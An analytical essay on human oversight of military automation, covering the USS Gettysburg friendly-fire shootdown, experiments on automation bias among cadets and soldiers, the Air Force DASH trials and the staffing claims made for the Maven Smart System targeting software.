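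Interviews showed that experienced officers seldom compared several courses of action. They worked out what kind of situation they were in, and the action mostly followed from that. They therefore need practice at noticing when their picture of the situation is wrong, rather than training in weighing options more carefully. One TADMUS course taught officers to treat their assessment as a story, look for facts that did not fit it, and ask what they would have to assume to explain those facts away. One such fact available on Vincennes was that nobody had detected the radar emissions of an F-14.

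Other studies dealt with how teams talk. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams to recognise rising stress and change how they communicated. Members learned to pass on information before anyone asked for it, and leaders gave short summaries of the situation. These teams did better in simulated battles than teams without the training. Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and colleagues had teams review their own exercises under four headings. One was supporting behaviour, which meant correcting each other's errors and helping anyone who was overloaded.

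The researchers also built a display that showed a track's history and the evidence for and against it being a threat. Crews who used it in simulations spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation and identified more of the important tracks early.

All this evidence comes from simulators, often with few teams, so it cannot show how many real shootdowns the training has prevented. Team training also works best when the people who will fight together can practise together, which the crew of USS Gettysburg had little chance to do.

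### The Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

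The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributed the shootdown to too little joint training, weak cohesion in the carrier's group of ships, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up and stepping in when a colleague or superior is making a mistake, which is close to what TADMUS had tried to teach. The press release did not mention faulty equipment, although the investigators had found a lot of it.

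Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had been with the group for only seven of the previous 45 days. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the investigation, reports that the cruiser was with the group on 23 per cent of flying days in the first three months of the deployment. A member of the strike group's staff told investigators that they never got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

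That night the carrier's aircraft had made the group's first strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen, and the Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles. Gettysburg's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the planning meeting, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. During the operation, commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges. Later, people aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

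#### The identification equipment

Gettysburg had three electronic ways of recognising a friendly aircraft: a coded query known as Mode 5; the position reports that aircraft transmit automatically over Link 16, a military data network; and another network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Shukla writes that all three had known problems when the ship deployed.

In the week before the shootdown, the officers' logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day. In the last five hours there were five more failures and resets, which the crew did not report to the strike group. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. It returned more than two hours before the missile launches, but investigators still listed a problem with the position reports. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning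 aircraft overhead was faulty.

The failures were more dangerous because not everyone knew about them. The sailors on duty did not know the identification system was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the equipment was sound.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains why this matters in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an early 2025 Station HYPO article. The system automatically queries a target before any shot and blocks the shot if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If the ship's own equipment loses a friendly aircraft's reply, the system doesn't block the shot, and the crew sees no answer, just as it would with an enemy missile.

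Eyer also says that developers delivered the ship's software with undisclosed faults that delayed Mode 5 replies, position reports and electronic-warfare messages. He says one operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and did not name his informants, so these details remain his claims. Navy officials later confirmed part of his account, telling reporters that the identification fault was in software and affected ships across the fleet.

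#### Who could have stopped it

Investigators found that, despite the bad equipment, people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The lead jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that he had lost his grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

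These findings are consistent, but they count information as available if anyone in the group had it. Somebody in the group knew that the jets were friendly. By Shukla's timeline, though, the cruiser detected the two tracks at 23:23 GMT and announced that it was firing at 23:24, so that knowledge had to reach the captain within a minute. Eyer writes that one woman on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was a friend, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

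The commanders on the carrier also had authority to intervene. The Navy runs air defence through "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. This is control by exception with an officer in place of the machine, and it has the same weakness. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, although a voice on the radio had said, "Stop shooting at us."

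Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators also concluded that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. That conclusion looks harder to defend, because the second launch came only about 40 seconds after the first. The admiral had very little time to learn of a mistake on another ship, be sure of it and get an order through.

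#### Who answered for it

Hodges left the ship in January 2025 after completing a standard two-year tour, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some reports say the Navy "relieved" him, which can sound like a dismissal, but the redacted investigation does not say whether he was removed for cause. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken action against "all the operators involved", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The measures ranged from making people requalify for their posts to proceedings under military law. The official declined to say who had received which.

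Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, publicly accepted some blame, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's poor equipment and limited proficiency. Eyer had worried that the Navy would blame a single captain and look no further. Its investigation did look beyond the captain, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone else faced consequences.

The Navy says it has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis software and started 15 training initiatives. So reports of the fault did eventually reach the developers, but only after a shootdown. Before that, the feedback loop had failed at the first step because the crew reset the equipment and carried on.

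The case is also relevant to how many skilled people an automated ship needs. Investigators found the crew's proficiency deficient. Eyer says such problems arise partly because the Navy gave up the long courses that taught operators how their equipment worked, so sailors now swap parts until something helps. The Navy also had 18,000 unfilled posts at sea, a senior official said, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). However, he was answering a question about the carrier's later collision with a merchant ship and did not give the shortage as a cause of the shootdown.

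### Does the organisation matter more than the machine?

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis with Patriot because the two systems have similar automatic functions but belong to different services. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and Army training relied on rote drills. The Navy assigned more people to identification and taught them that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that training and procedure determine how much operators depend on the machine. They use the Vincennes as an example of what can go wrong when people distrust a system that is right, so they do not present the Navy's approach as safe.

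The evidence for this is fairly thin. The study gives no accident rate for either system, and the services differ in more than their policies. A Patriot crew of three in 2003 was guarding against ballistic missiles and had only seconds to decide, while a cruiser has a large crew and often has minutes. We can't tell how much of any difference in results comes from training.

According to Breaking Defense, investigators criticised the Gettysburg's crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Kahn and colleagues associate that fault with the Army, but the Gettysburg is a Navy ship. A service's general attitude to automation evidently does not predict how a particular crew will behave in a given incident.

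A Navy training manual from 1991, which the study cites as evidence of healthy scepticism, shows part of the reason. It warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and advises having friendly aircraft look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, sailors must assume that the contact is an enemy. Under pressure, a sceptical crew may therefore follow the same rule as a trusting one. Crews need to know when the equipment has failed five times in the past five hours, and general warnings can't replace that information.

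The Gettysburg case supports the study in another way. Over 30 Navy warships took part in the fighting in the region, and officials said the identification fault was not confined to cruisers, but they mentioned no other ship that had shot down a friendly aircraft. If other ships had the same fault without the same result, something besides the software must have mattered, and limited joint training and unreported failures are good candidates. Comparing Navy ships with each other is better than comparing the Army with the Navy, because the service and the technology are the same. The comparison still isn't controlled, because Gettysburg was running the air defence of a whole group on its first night of strikes, so its crew had more opportunities than most to make this mistake.

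I would not read either case as showing that organisation matters *more* than the machine.

### Would automatic mode have done better?

Aegis had the right data in 1988, but whether the airliner would have survived if the computer had made the decision depends on the firing rule. The computer would not have fired if the rule required the target to be descending towards the ship, but it would have shot the airliner down, perhaps sooner than the crew did, if the rule was to fire at anything approaching from Iran without a friendly military reply. The captain, who was expecting an attack, would have chosen the rule.

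An automatic rule on the Gettysburg that relied on Mode 5 could well have fired at all three jets, including the one the crew spared. But without the computer, which had already helped the group defend itself successfully for hours, the crew would have had to sort out drones, missiles and returning aircraft by hand.

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct information from their ship's systems, while the crew of the Gettysburg believed incorrect information from theirs despite having other evidence against it. Two accidents cannot show which kind of error is more common, and they give no general reason to remove the operator or to assume that keeping one is enough.

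## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer in advance, so they can measure how often people accept a machine's wrong advice or reject its correct advice. They can also change one thing at a time, such as whether the advice comes from software or from a person. Several recent experiments with cadets or serving soldiers found less blind acceptance than many critics of military AI expect. But these experiments measured acceptance in quite different ways, and some of the headline figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

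### West Point cadets and the aircraft test

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), one of the most direct tests, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

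In the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the study's statistical model's estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The public's average practice score was only 52 per cent, barely better than chance, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. However, the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

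The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make wrong rejection far more common than wrong acceptance. I suspect these figures are much too high. According to the study, they cover advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials counted are almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind (about 519, based on the reported shares). If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer was counted as rejecting correct advice. The study is therefore much better evidence about wrong acceptance than about wrong rejection.

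The public's answers came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had used the survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They found that knowing a little about AI can be worse than knowing more, because people who know a little tend to overestimate their understanding. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, with about 14 per cent answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with about 0.3 per cent of the adults surveyed (25 of 9,000).

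In the West Point model, neither a person's AI background nor their stated trust in AI predicted who would accept wrong advice. This result does not show that teaching officers about AI prevents the error. The model included only straight-line relationships, so it could have missed a curved one. The cadets' advantage might come from military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or the three years between the surveys.

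The result about stated trust is also a reason to be careful with attitude surveys. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to learn what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such a survey helps predict whether officers will welcome a system, but it may be of little use in predicting whether they will catch its mistakes.

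### Soldiers who discount the machine

The largest of these studies suggests that military personnel trust software too little. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close copy of a real targeting system's interface. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

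Aversion to software is measured relative to trust in humans, so people can trust software less than humans and still trust it too much. Suppose officers approve 80 of every 100 strikes proposed by human analysts and 70 of every 100 proposed by software. If 40 of the software's 100 proposals are bad, only 60 are good, so the officers must have approved at least ten bad ones. To know whether reviewers protect anyone, we need the share of bad proposals that they stop.

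The effect of extra detail is ambiguous in the same way. The abstract says that explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation, which may well be true, but higher approval is an improvement only if the additional approvals are correct. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

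In an Australian experiment, labels like those of object-recognition software did not significantly affect how often officer cadets made the correct decision about whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 cadets to act as gunners controlling a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and had to click to shoot if the stranger showed hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones, and others had none.

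In one set of clips, the task was probably too easy for labels to help. In the other, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, and the cadets did much worse with the camera. If the published coefficients are from an ordinary logit model, they imply that in the sharper footage cadets were right about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle and 29 per cent with the camera. Correct labels could therefore have prevented many mistakes, but apparently did not.

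Many cadets may have ignored the labels, because the researchers had told them that labels might be wrong and they could see the scene for themselves. The experiment was also so small that it could have missed a moderate effect. Even so, it is a useful counterexample to the assumption, common among supporters and critics of military AI, that people will take notice of whatever the software displays.

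### What changes the rate of wrong acceptance

Time pressure probably makes people accept more errors, but the direct evidence is somewhat weak. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) reports that people who received instant AI cues averaged 87.1 per cent accuracy when the cues were right and 50.2 per cent when the cues were deceptive and the workload was high. This comparison is between right and wrong cues, so it doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

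*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, describes a Wharton School study in which users followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty answer instead of overriding it. The participants were not soldiers, and this is a second-hand account, so the size of the effect may not carry over to targeting.

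The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made hardly any difference. Members of the public responded to neither description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in service if better-tested systems were more accurate. In the experiment, though, the description gave no indication of accuracy, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. A contractor's unjustified claim of thorough testing would presumably have influenced the cadets just as much.

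Experience with a reliable machine may make its rare errors harder to catch. In a 2016 review quoted by the West Point study, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations has good reason to trust the next one, and less practice at finding errors.

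A duty to give reasons might help by making people look for evidence before they approve. It would address what Dobos and colleagues call moral buffering, the tendency to shift some of the guilt for a decision onto a machine. They cite a 2006 article by the engineer Mary Cummings, whose earlier work examined operators redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Psychologists were studying accountability and checking by 1996, but neither the West Point nor the Australian experiment tested such a duty. If officers had to justify only their refusals, approving would become the easier choice, and they could accept more wrong recommendations.

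Pay and targets can also lead people to accept too many machine recommendations. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a civilian image-labelling experiment with a time limit, participants could accept the AI's label or take the extra step of moving to another screen to work out the answer themselves. People in that position may accept too many labels even when they understand the machine's abilities, simply because their employer counts completed cases.

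### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force's 2025 trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), tested how quickly people and software could produce recommendations, rather than how people approved them. At each event, companies and a military software team spent about two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle.

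| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible and allowed against something detected | Decision time fell to about a seventh | Machine errors "on par" with human error |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with humans |
| DASH 3, September | Plan a sequence of actions | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for humans | 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable, against 48 per cent for humans |

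In the first trial, crews worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then faced similar scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, says that an assessment team compared the two and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions. But the crews used their existing tools first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A fairer design would have given half the crews the software first.

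In the second trial, two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to review them. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that staff made three plans in about 16 minutes while AI tools made ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the AI plans would work. In one case, according to the official account, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent.

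Nobody can read 6,000 solutions, so software has to discard most of them before an officer looks. War on the Rocks (2026) calls the danger a "triage trap", in which the system presents one best target and the commander never sees the alternatives. Training the commander to be sceptical helps much less if there is nothing to compare that target with.

The third trial's 97 and 48 per cent are the most impressive figures, but according to Breaking Defense (2026), the Air Force evaluated the plans in its own trial. The official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), doesn't name the judges, give criteria for a "viable" plan, or say whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. The simulation largely excluded weather, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays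 by hand.

The difference in speed is too large for these problems to explain, but the difference in quality is less certain, particularly because the two earlier trials found machines and people about equally accurate.

None of the three official accounts gives the share of bad machine plans that operators caught, but they do describe growing trust. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the third trial as a sceptic, said her trust increased because some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That seems reasonable if the officer has time to fix what is left.

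### What a reviewer is worth

A reviewer's value depends on the share of wrong recommendations they stop and the share of right ones they reject. In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 target recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who has ten minutes for each catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 5 per cent of the right ones.

The reviewer stops 50 bad recommendations, lets the other 50 through and wrongly refuses 45 good ones. Of the 905 that go ahead, 5.5 per cent are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review. The total number of mistakes falls only from 100 to 95, but 45 of them are now wrong refusals. If a wrong approval could kill a family and a wrong refusal only delays a strike, the review is clearly worthwhile. If the recommendations are to shoot down missiles heading for a ship, the 45 wrong refusals could be worse than the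 50 errors prevented.

A reviewer given one minute might accept more outputs, catching 20 per cent of the errors and rejecting 2 per cent of the correct outputs. Or the reviewer might become nervous and reject a fifth of all outputs, more or less at random.

| Invented case, 1,000 recommendations | Wrong ones approved | Right ones rejected | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 0 | 10% |
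| Ten minutes each | 50 | 45 | 5.5% |
| One minute, accepts more | 80 | 18 | 8.3% |
| One minute, rejects at random | 80 | 180 | 10% |

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that review is careful. The nervous reviewer refuses 200 recommendations instead of 95, but the approved ones are no more accurate than they would be with no reviewer. In general, if a reviewer rejects a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *r* of the right ones, the approved recommendations become more accurate only when *c* is larger than *r*. When the two are equal, the reviewer approves fewer recommendations, but the same proportion of them are right.

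When *r* is larger than *c*, intervention makes things worse. Kahn (2025) gives a likely real example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because a crash is more likely if they make manual corrections than if they leave the computer alone.

Armies usually shorten reviews to handle more targets. In the time it takes to review 1,000 recommendations at ten minutes each, a reviewer can get through 10,000 at one minute each. Suppose the system still errs in 10 per cent of cases, and the reviewer catches half the errors at the slower pace but only 20 per cent when hurried. The number of wrong recommendations that go ahead then rises from 50 to 800. A second reviewer would help less than it seems, because two people looking at the same screen tend to miss the same subtle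 errors.

### From volunteers to crews

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and its reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the points in a course. Nobody taking it was tired, frightened or responsible for a death, so its 8.3 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often officers in combat accept wrong advice.

Some differences suggest that real crews would do worse. About half of the advice in that experiment was wrong, so cadets had good reason to stay alert. An officer who has used a mostly accurate system for months might not stay alert. Both groups of cadets could also look at the aircraft or the stranger for themselves, which the Patriot crews of 2003 could not do.

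Other differences favour real crews, who may know how the system usually behaves, have colleagues to consult and care far more about the result. The Israeli participants were military personnel using a realistic interface, which makes them better stand-ins than students, though they too knew that no strike would follow. Experiments also leave out the conditions that commanders set. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army whose procedures call for too much trust in an algorithm will get bad results even if no individual is biased. The brief approvals reported from Gaza may result as much from such procedures as from the psychology of the people approving.

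Experiments are more reliable for comparing conditions than for estimating rates. If a claim that a machine was extensively tested nearly doubles how often cadets change their minds, it will probably have some influence on officers too, even if officers' rates with and without the claim both differ from the cadets'. The evidence doesn't support general claims that soldiers trust AI too much or too little, because the answer changed with the task, the information on the screen and the definition of error.

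The Air Force could improve on this evidence fairly cheaply, because its trials already bring together working crews, realistic scenarios and a laboratory that records performance and workload. Organisers could plant known bad plans among the good ones, vary the time allowed, and publish how many good and bad plans the crews approved.

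## Maven Smart System: the claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000

American forces use Maven Smart System software to find targets and pass them to the units that strike them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that a cell of roughly 20 people using it had matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This is the best-known figure for how many people targeting software can replace, and it comes from a series of US Army exercises, not a controlled experiment. Emelia Probasco also co-wrote the Georgetown comparison of Patriot and Aegis described earlier.

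Read literally, the claim means that software made 99 of every 100 people unnecessary. Maven probably saves a lot of labour, but how much depends on how the 20 people's work matched that of the 2,000 and on who counts as a member of each cell.

### How a detection becomes a target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, mentions five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. The project began with computer vision, software that picks objects out of an image. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industrial partner. Palantir's software, the Maven Smart System, shows the detected objects on a shared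 digital map.

The map also shows satellite pictures, radar images, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the number of data sources at 179 in 2024 for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

Suppose a satellite photographs a tank. An image-recognition model draws a yellow box around it and adds a label, which an analyst confirms or rejects. If the analyst confirms it, the detection can become a proposed target. The software sends the proposal to the officers who choose targets, then to a firing unit, and finally back to analysts who examine the damage. It also ranks the weapons that could hit the tank, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.

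In terms of the nine steps of a firing decision, the work divides roughly like this:

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect, locate, identify | Marks objects and proposes labels | Confirm or reject the labels |
| Check lawfulness | Shows friendly forces and civilian populations | Decide whether the target is valid |
| Rank | Holds the list of targets and helps to order it | Set the priorities |
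| Assign a weapon | Recommends and ranks weapons | Choose one |
| Approve and fire | Passes on the request and the order | Give the order and fire |
| Assess | Shows new images and stores the results | Judge the damage |

Maven is therefore a decision-support system that works under control by consent. But its early steps influence the later decisions, as they do in the air-base software.

Since late 2024 Maven has also included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to CSIS, they let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Manson says they speed up the steps around finding targets in images but do not find the targets themselves. The first was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon ordered removed in 2026 after a dispute over limits on its use. Palantir has turned to models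 from other companies. Any earlier checks on Claude's answers are weak evidence of how well its replacements answer.

### Where the figures come from

The 20 people belonged to the targeting cell of the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. Since 2020 the Corps has used exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop Maven. The exercises start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. In the first exercise, software found a tank in satellite images, a person approved the strike, and the software signalled a rocket launcher. The process took 743 minutes, and the Corps later reported getting it below one minute.

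Probasco studied how the Corps and its contractors built the software, rather than how many people it saved. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched a development exercise in June 2023. She makes the comparison with 2003 in a few sentences, without giving a source for either staff number, defining "performance" or explaining how anyone compared the two cells. Some of this may be secret, since she left out details of a system still in operational use. The Corps also shared data with the team under a cooperation agreement, which gave the researchers unusual access but did not make the comparison an independent audit.

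Other writers have made the claim stronger. Probasco wrote that the Corps had matched the earlier cell's "performance" and, in her conclusion, its "efficiency". Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* changed this to "the same workload". Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* also describes the targeting workload of 20 soldiers as a striking result of the exercises.

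Two targeting cells can perform equally well with very different workloads. For example, a large cell might handle 200 targets a day and a small cell only two, with both taking 30 minutes per target. The small cell would match the large one's speed while doing a hundredth of its work. If "efficiency" has its usual sense of output per person, equal efficiency would mean that 20 people produced one per cent of what 2,000 did. Probasco presumably meant something more impressive, such as equal speed or equal numbers of targets, but only equal numbers, at similar quality, would justify saying that 20 people did the work of 2,000.

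### Who belongs to the cell

Two thousand is a surprisingly large number for one targeting cell. It may cover much of a headquarters, including people who planned flights, refuelling and the use of airspace. Probasco's wording, that the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members", is consistent with this. If the 2003 figure includes supporting staff and the later one does not, part of the hundredfold fall is due to counting different groups of people.

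Shifts could also affect the comparison, because the 2003 cell had to work around the clock for weeks. If the 20 people were a single shift, and an army needed five such crews for continuous cover, as in the battery example above, it would need 100 people. That would be a twentyfold saving, which is still very large.

Many people who made the small cell possible worked outside it. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies had taken part in developing Maven, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, recruited and managed the others, and another, MORSE, tested the software continuously. Palantir engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises and went with them on deployments. The count of 20 also apparently leaves out remote analysts and the people who maintained the networks.

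The recognition models also depend on people who label images for them to learn from. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took charge of Maven's image recognition in 2022, awarded a labelling contract in 2025 worth up to $708 million over seven years. If the agency spent the full amount evenly and each labeller cost $100,000 a year, the contract would pay for about 1,000 people. Real spending may be much lower, and all 1,000 should not be attributed to one cell, because every user of the models benefits from their work. But if 50 cells shared them equally, each cell's share would be 20 labellers, the same number of people the Corps counted in the cell itself.

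Maven has also done work that nobody did before, which makes "people saved" hard to define. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts, who would never have been hired. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went unwatched. Software that searches such footage lets an army see more without eliminating anyone's job.

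### Comparing an exercise with 2003

An exercise is easier than a war because the targets are practice targets, few if any civilians are nearby, and nobody is trying to kill the staff. In a war, the enemy may also jam radios, move at night or put out decoys, and a cell that copes for a few days may be unable to keep going for a month. The Corps may have added some of these problems to its exercises, but the published comparison does not describe the conditions.

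A more basic difficulty is that the two staffs worked 20 years apart. The Corps in 2023 had better satellites, faster networks and more digital records than the staff of 2003, so even a cell without Maven would presumably have needed fewer people. To isolate the software's effect, the Corps would have to give the same targets to two similar cells, one using Maven and the other using the best alternative then available.

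In an exercise, unlike in war, the organisers know where every target is, so they can count the tanks the software missed and the trucks it misidentified as tanks. Scarlet Dragon could therefore have produced an unusually good comparison of speed, staffing and errors together.

The saving could still be real. Before Maven, people moved information by hand between eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the project, said in 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting and left the analysis unchanged, each person could analyse about 33 times as much. Cukor's figures are imprecise, but they show how joining systems together could save far more labour than image recognition alone. A hundredfold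 gain would also require the analysis to become three times as fast.

### Eighty targets an hour against thirty

Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, February 2024) gives a smaller estimate. A senior targeting officer told Manson that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is about 2.7 times as many, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

The officer was estimating how fast one person could do one part of the process, while Probasco was comparing how many people two whole cells needed, so both figures could be correct. Suppose a cell has 90 people who collect information and 10 who decide on targets. Software lets six people do the collecting, and because each decider now works 2.7 times as fast, four are enough. The cell shrinks tenfold, from 100 people to 10, although no decider became ten times faster. If 30 engineers and labellers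 elsewhere keep the software working, the whole organisation has gone from 100 people to 40.

If everyone in the 2003 cell had become 2.7 times as productive and nothing else had changed, the cell would still have needed 750 people. So the officer's estimate cannot fully explain Probasco's figure. The rest of the reduction would have to come from jobs that disappeared, jobs that moved outside the cell, a lighter workload or a different way of counting.

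The smaller figure is easier to interpret because it compares the same officer with and without the software. But it is one man's estimate, not the result of a timed trial, and it doesn't measure whether his decisions were right. Before he had the software, he may have spent the 75 seconds it saved him opening files and copying coordinates, in which case deciding faster is a clear improvement. If he spent them looking at the image again, he became faster partly by checking less.

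Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target (Breaking Defense, 2025). This is a goal, although people sometimes quote it as an achievement. If each officer made 80 decisions an hour, it would take 12 or 13 officers doing nothing else, which would leave seven or eight people in a 20-person cell for every other job.

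### Soldiers and engineers in the same room

Maven's developers may have improved on the older systems more by correcting faults than by reducing staff. The Gettysburg's crew had not reported their equipment's faults, and reports about Patriot training mostly led to no changes. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers could take complaints to an engineer at the next desk.

The Corps worked in 90-day cycles. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, its AI fires officer, set a goal for each, such as speeding up a particular part of targeting, instead of writing a long list of fixed requirements. Companies then built something to meet it. Sometimes two or more worked on the same task so that the Corps could compare their products. An exercise at the end of the cycle showed whether the new version helped, and the results shaped the next goal. ECS Federal could add or drop companies depending on how promising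 their software looked.

Probasco's team saw engineers teaching soldiers and marines to use the system and noting which features frustrated them. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed and told the developers, who improved it for different kinds of weather. A fault like this usually means that the model learned from too few pictures of certain conditions, such as snow. To fix it, people have to collect new pictures, label the objects in them, retrain the model and test it on pictures it has not seen.

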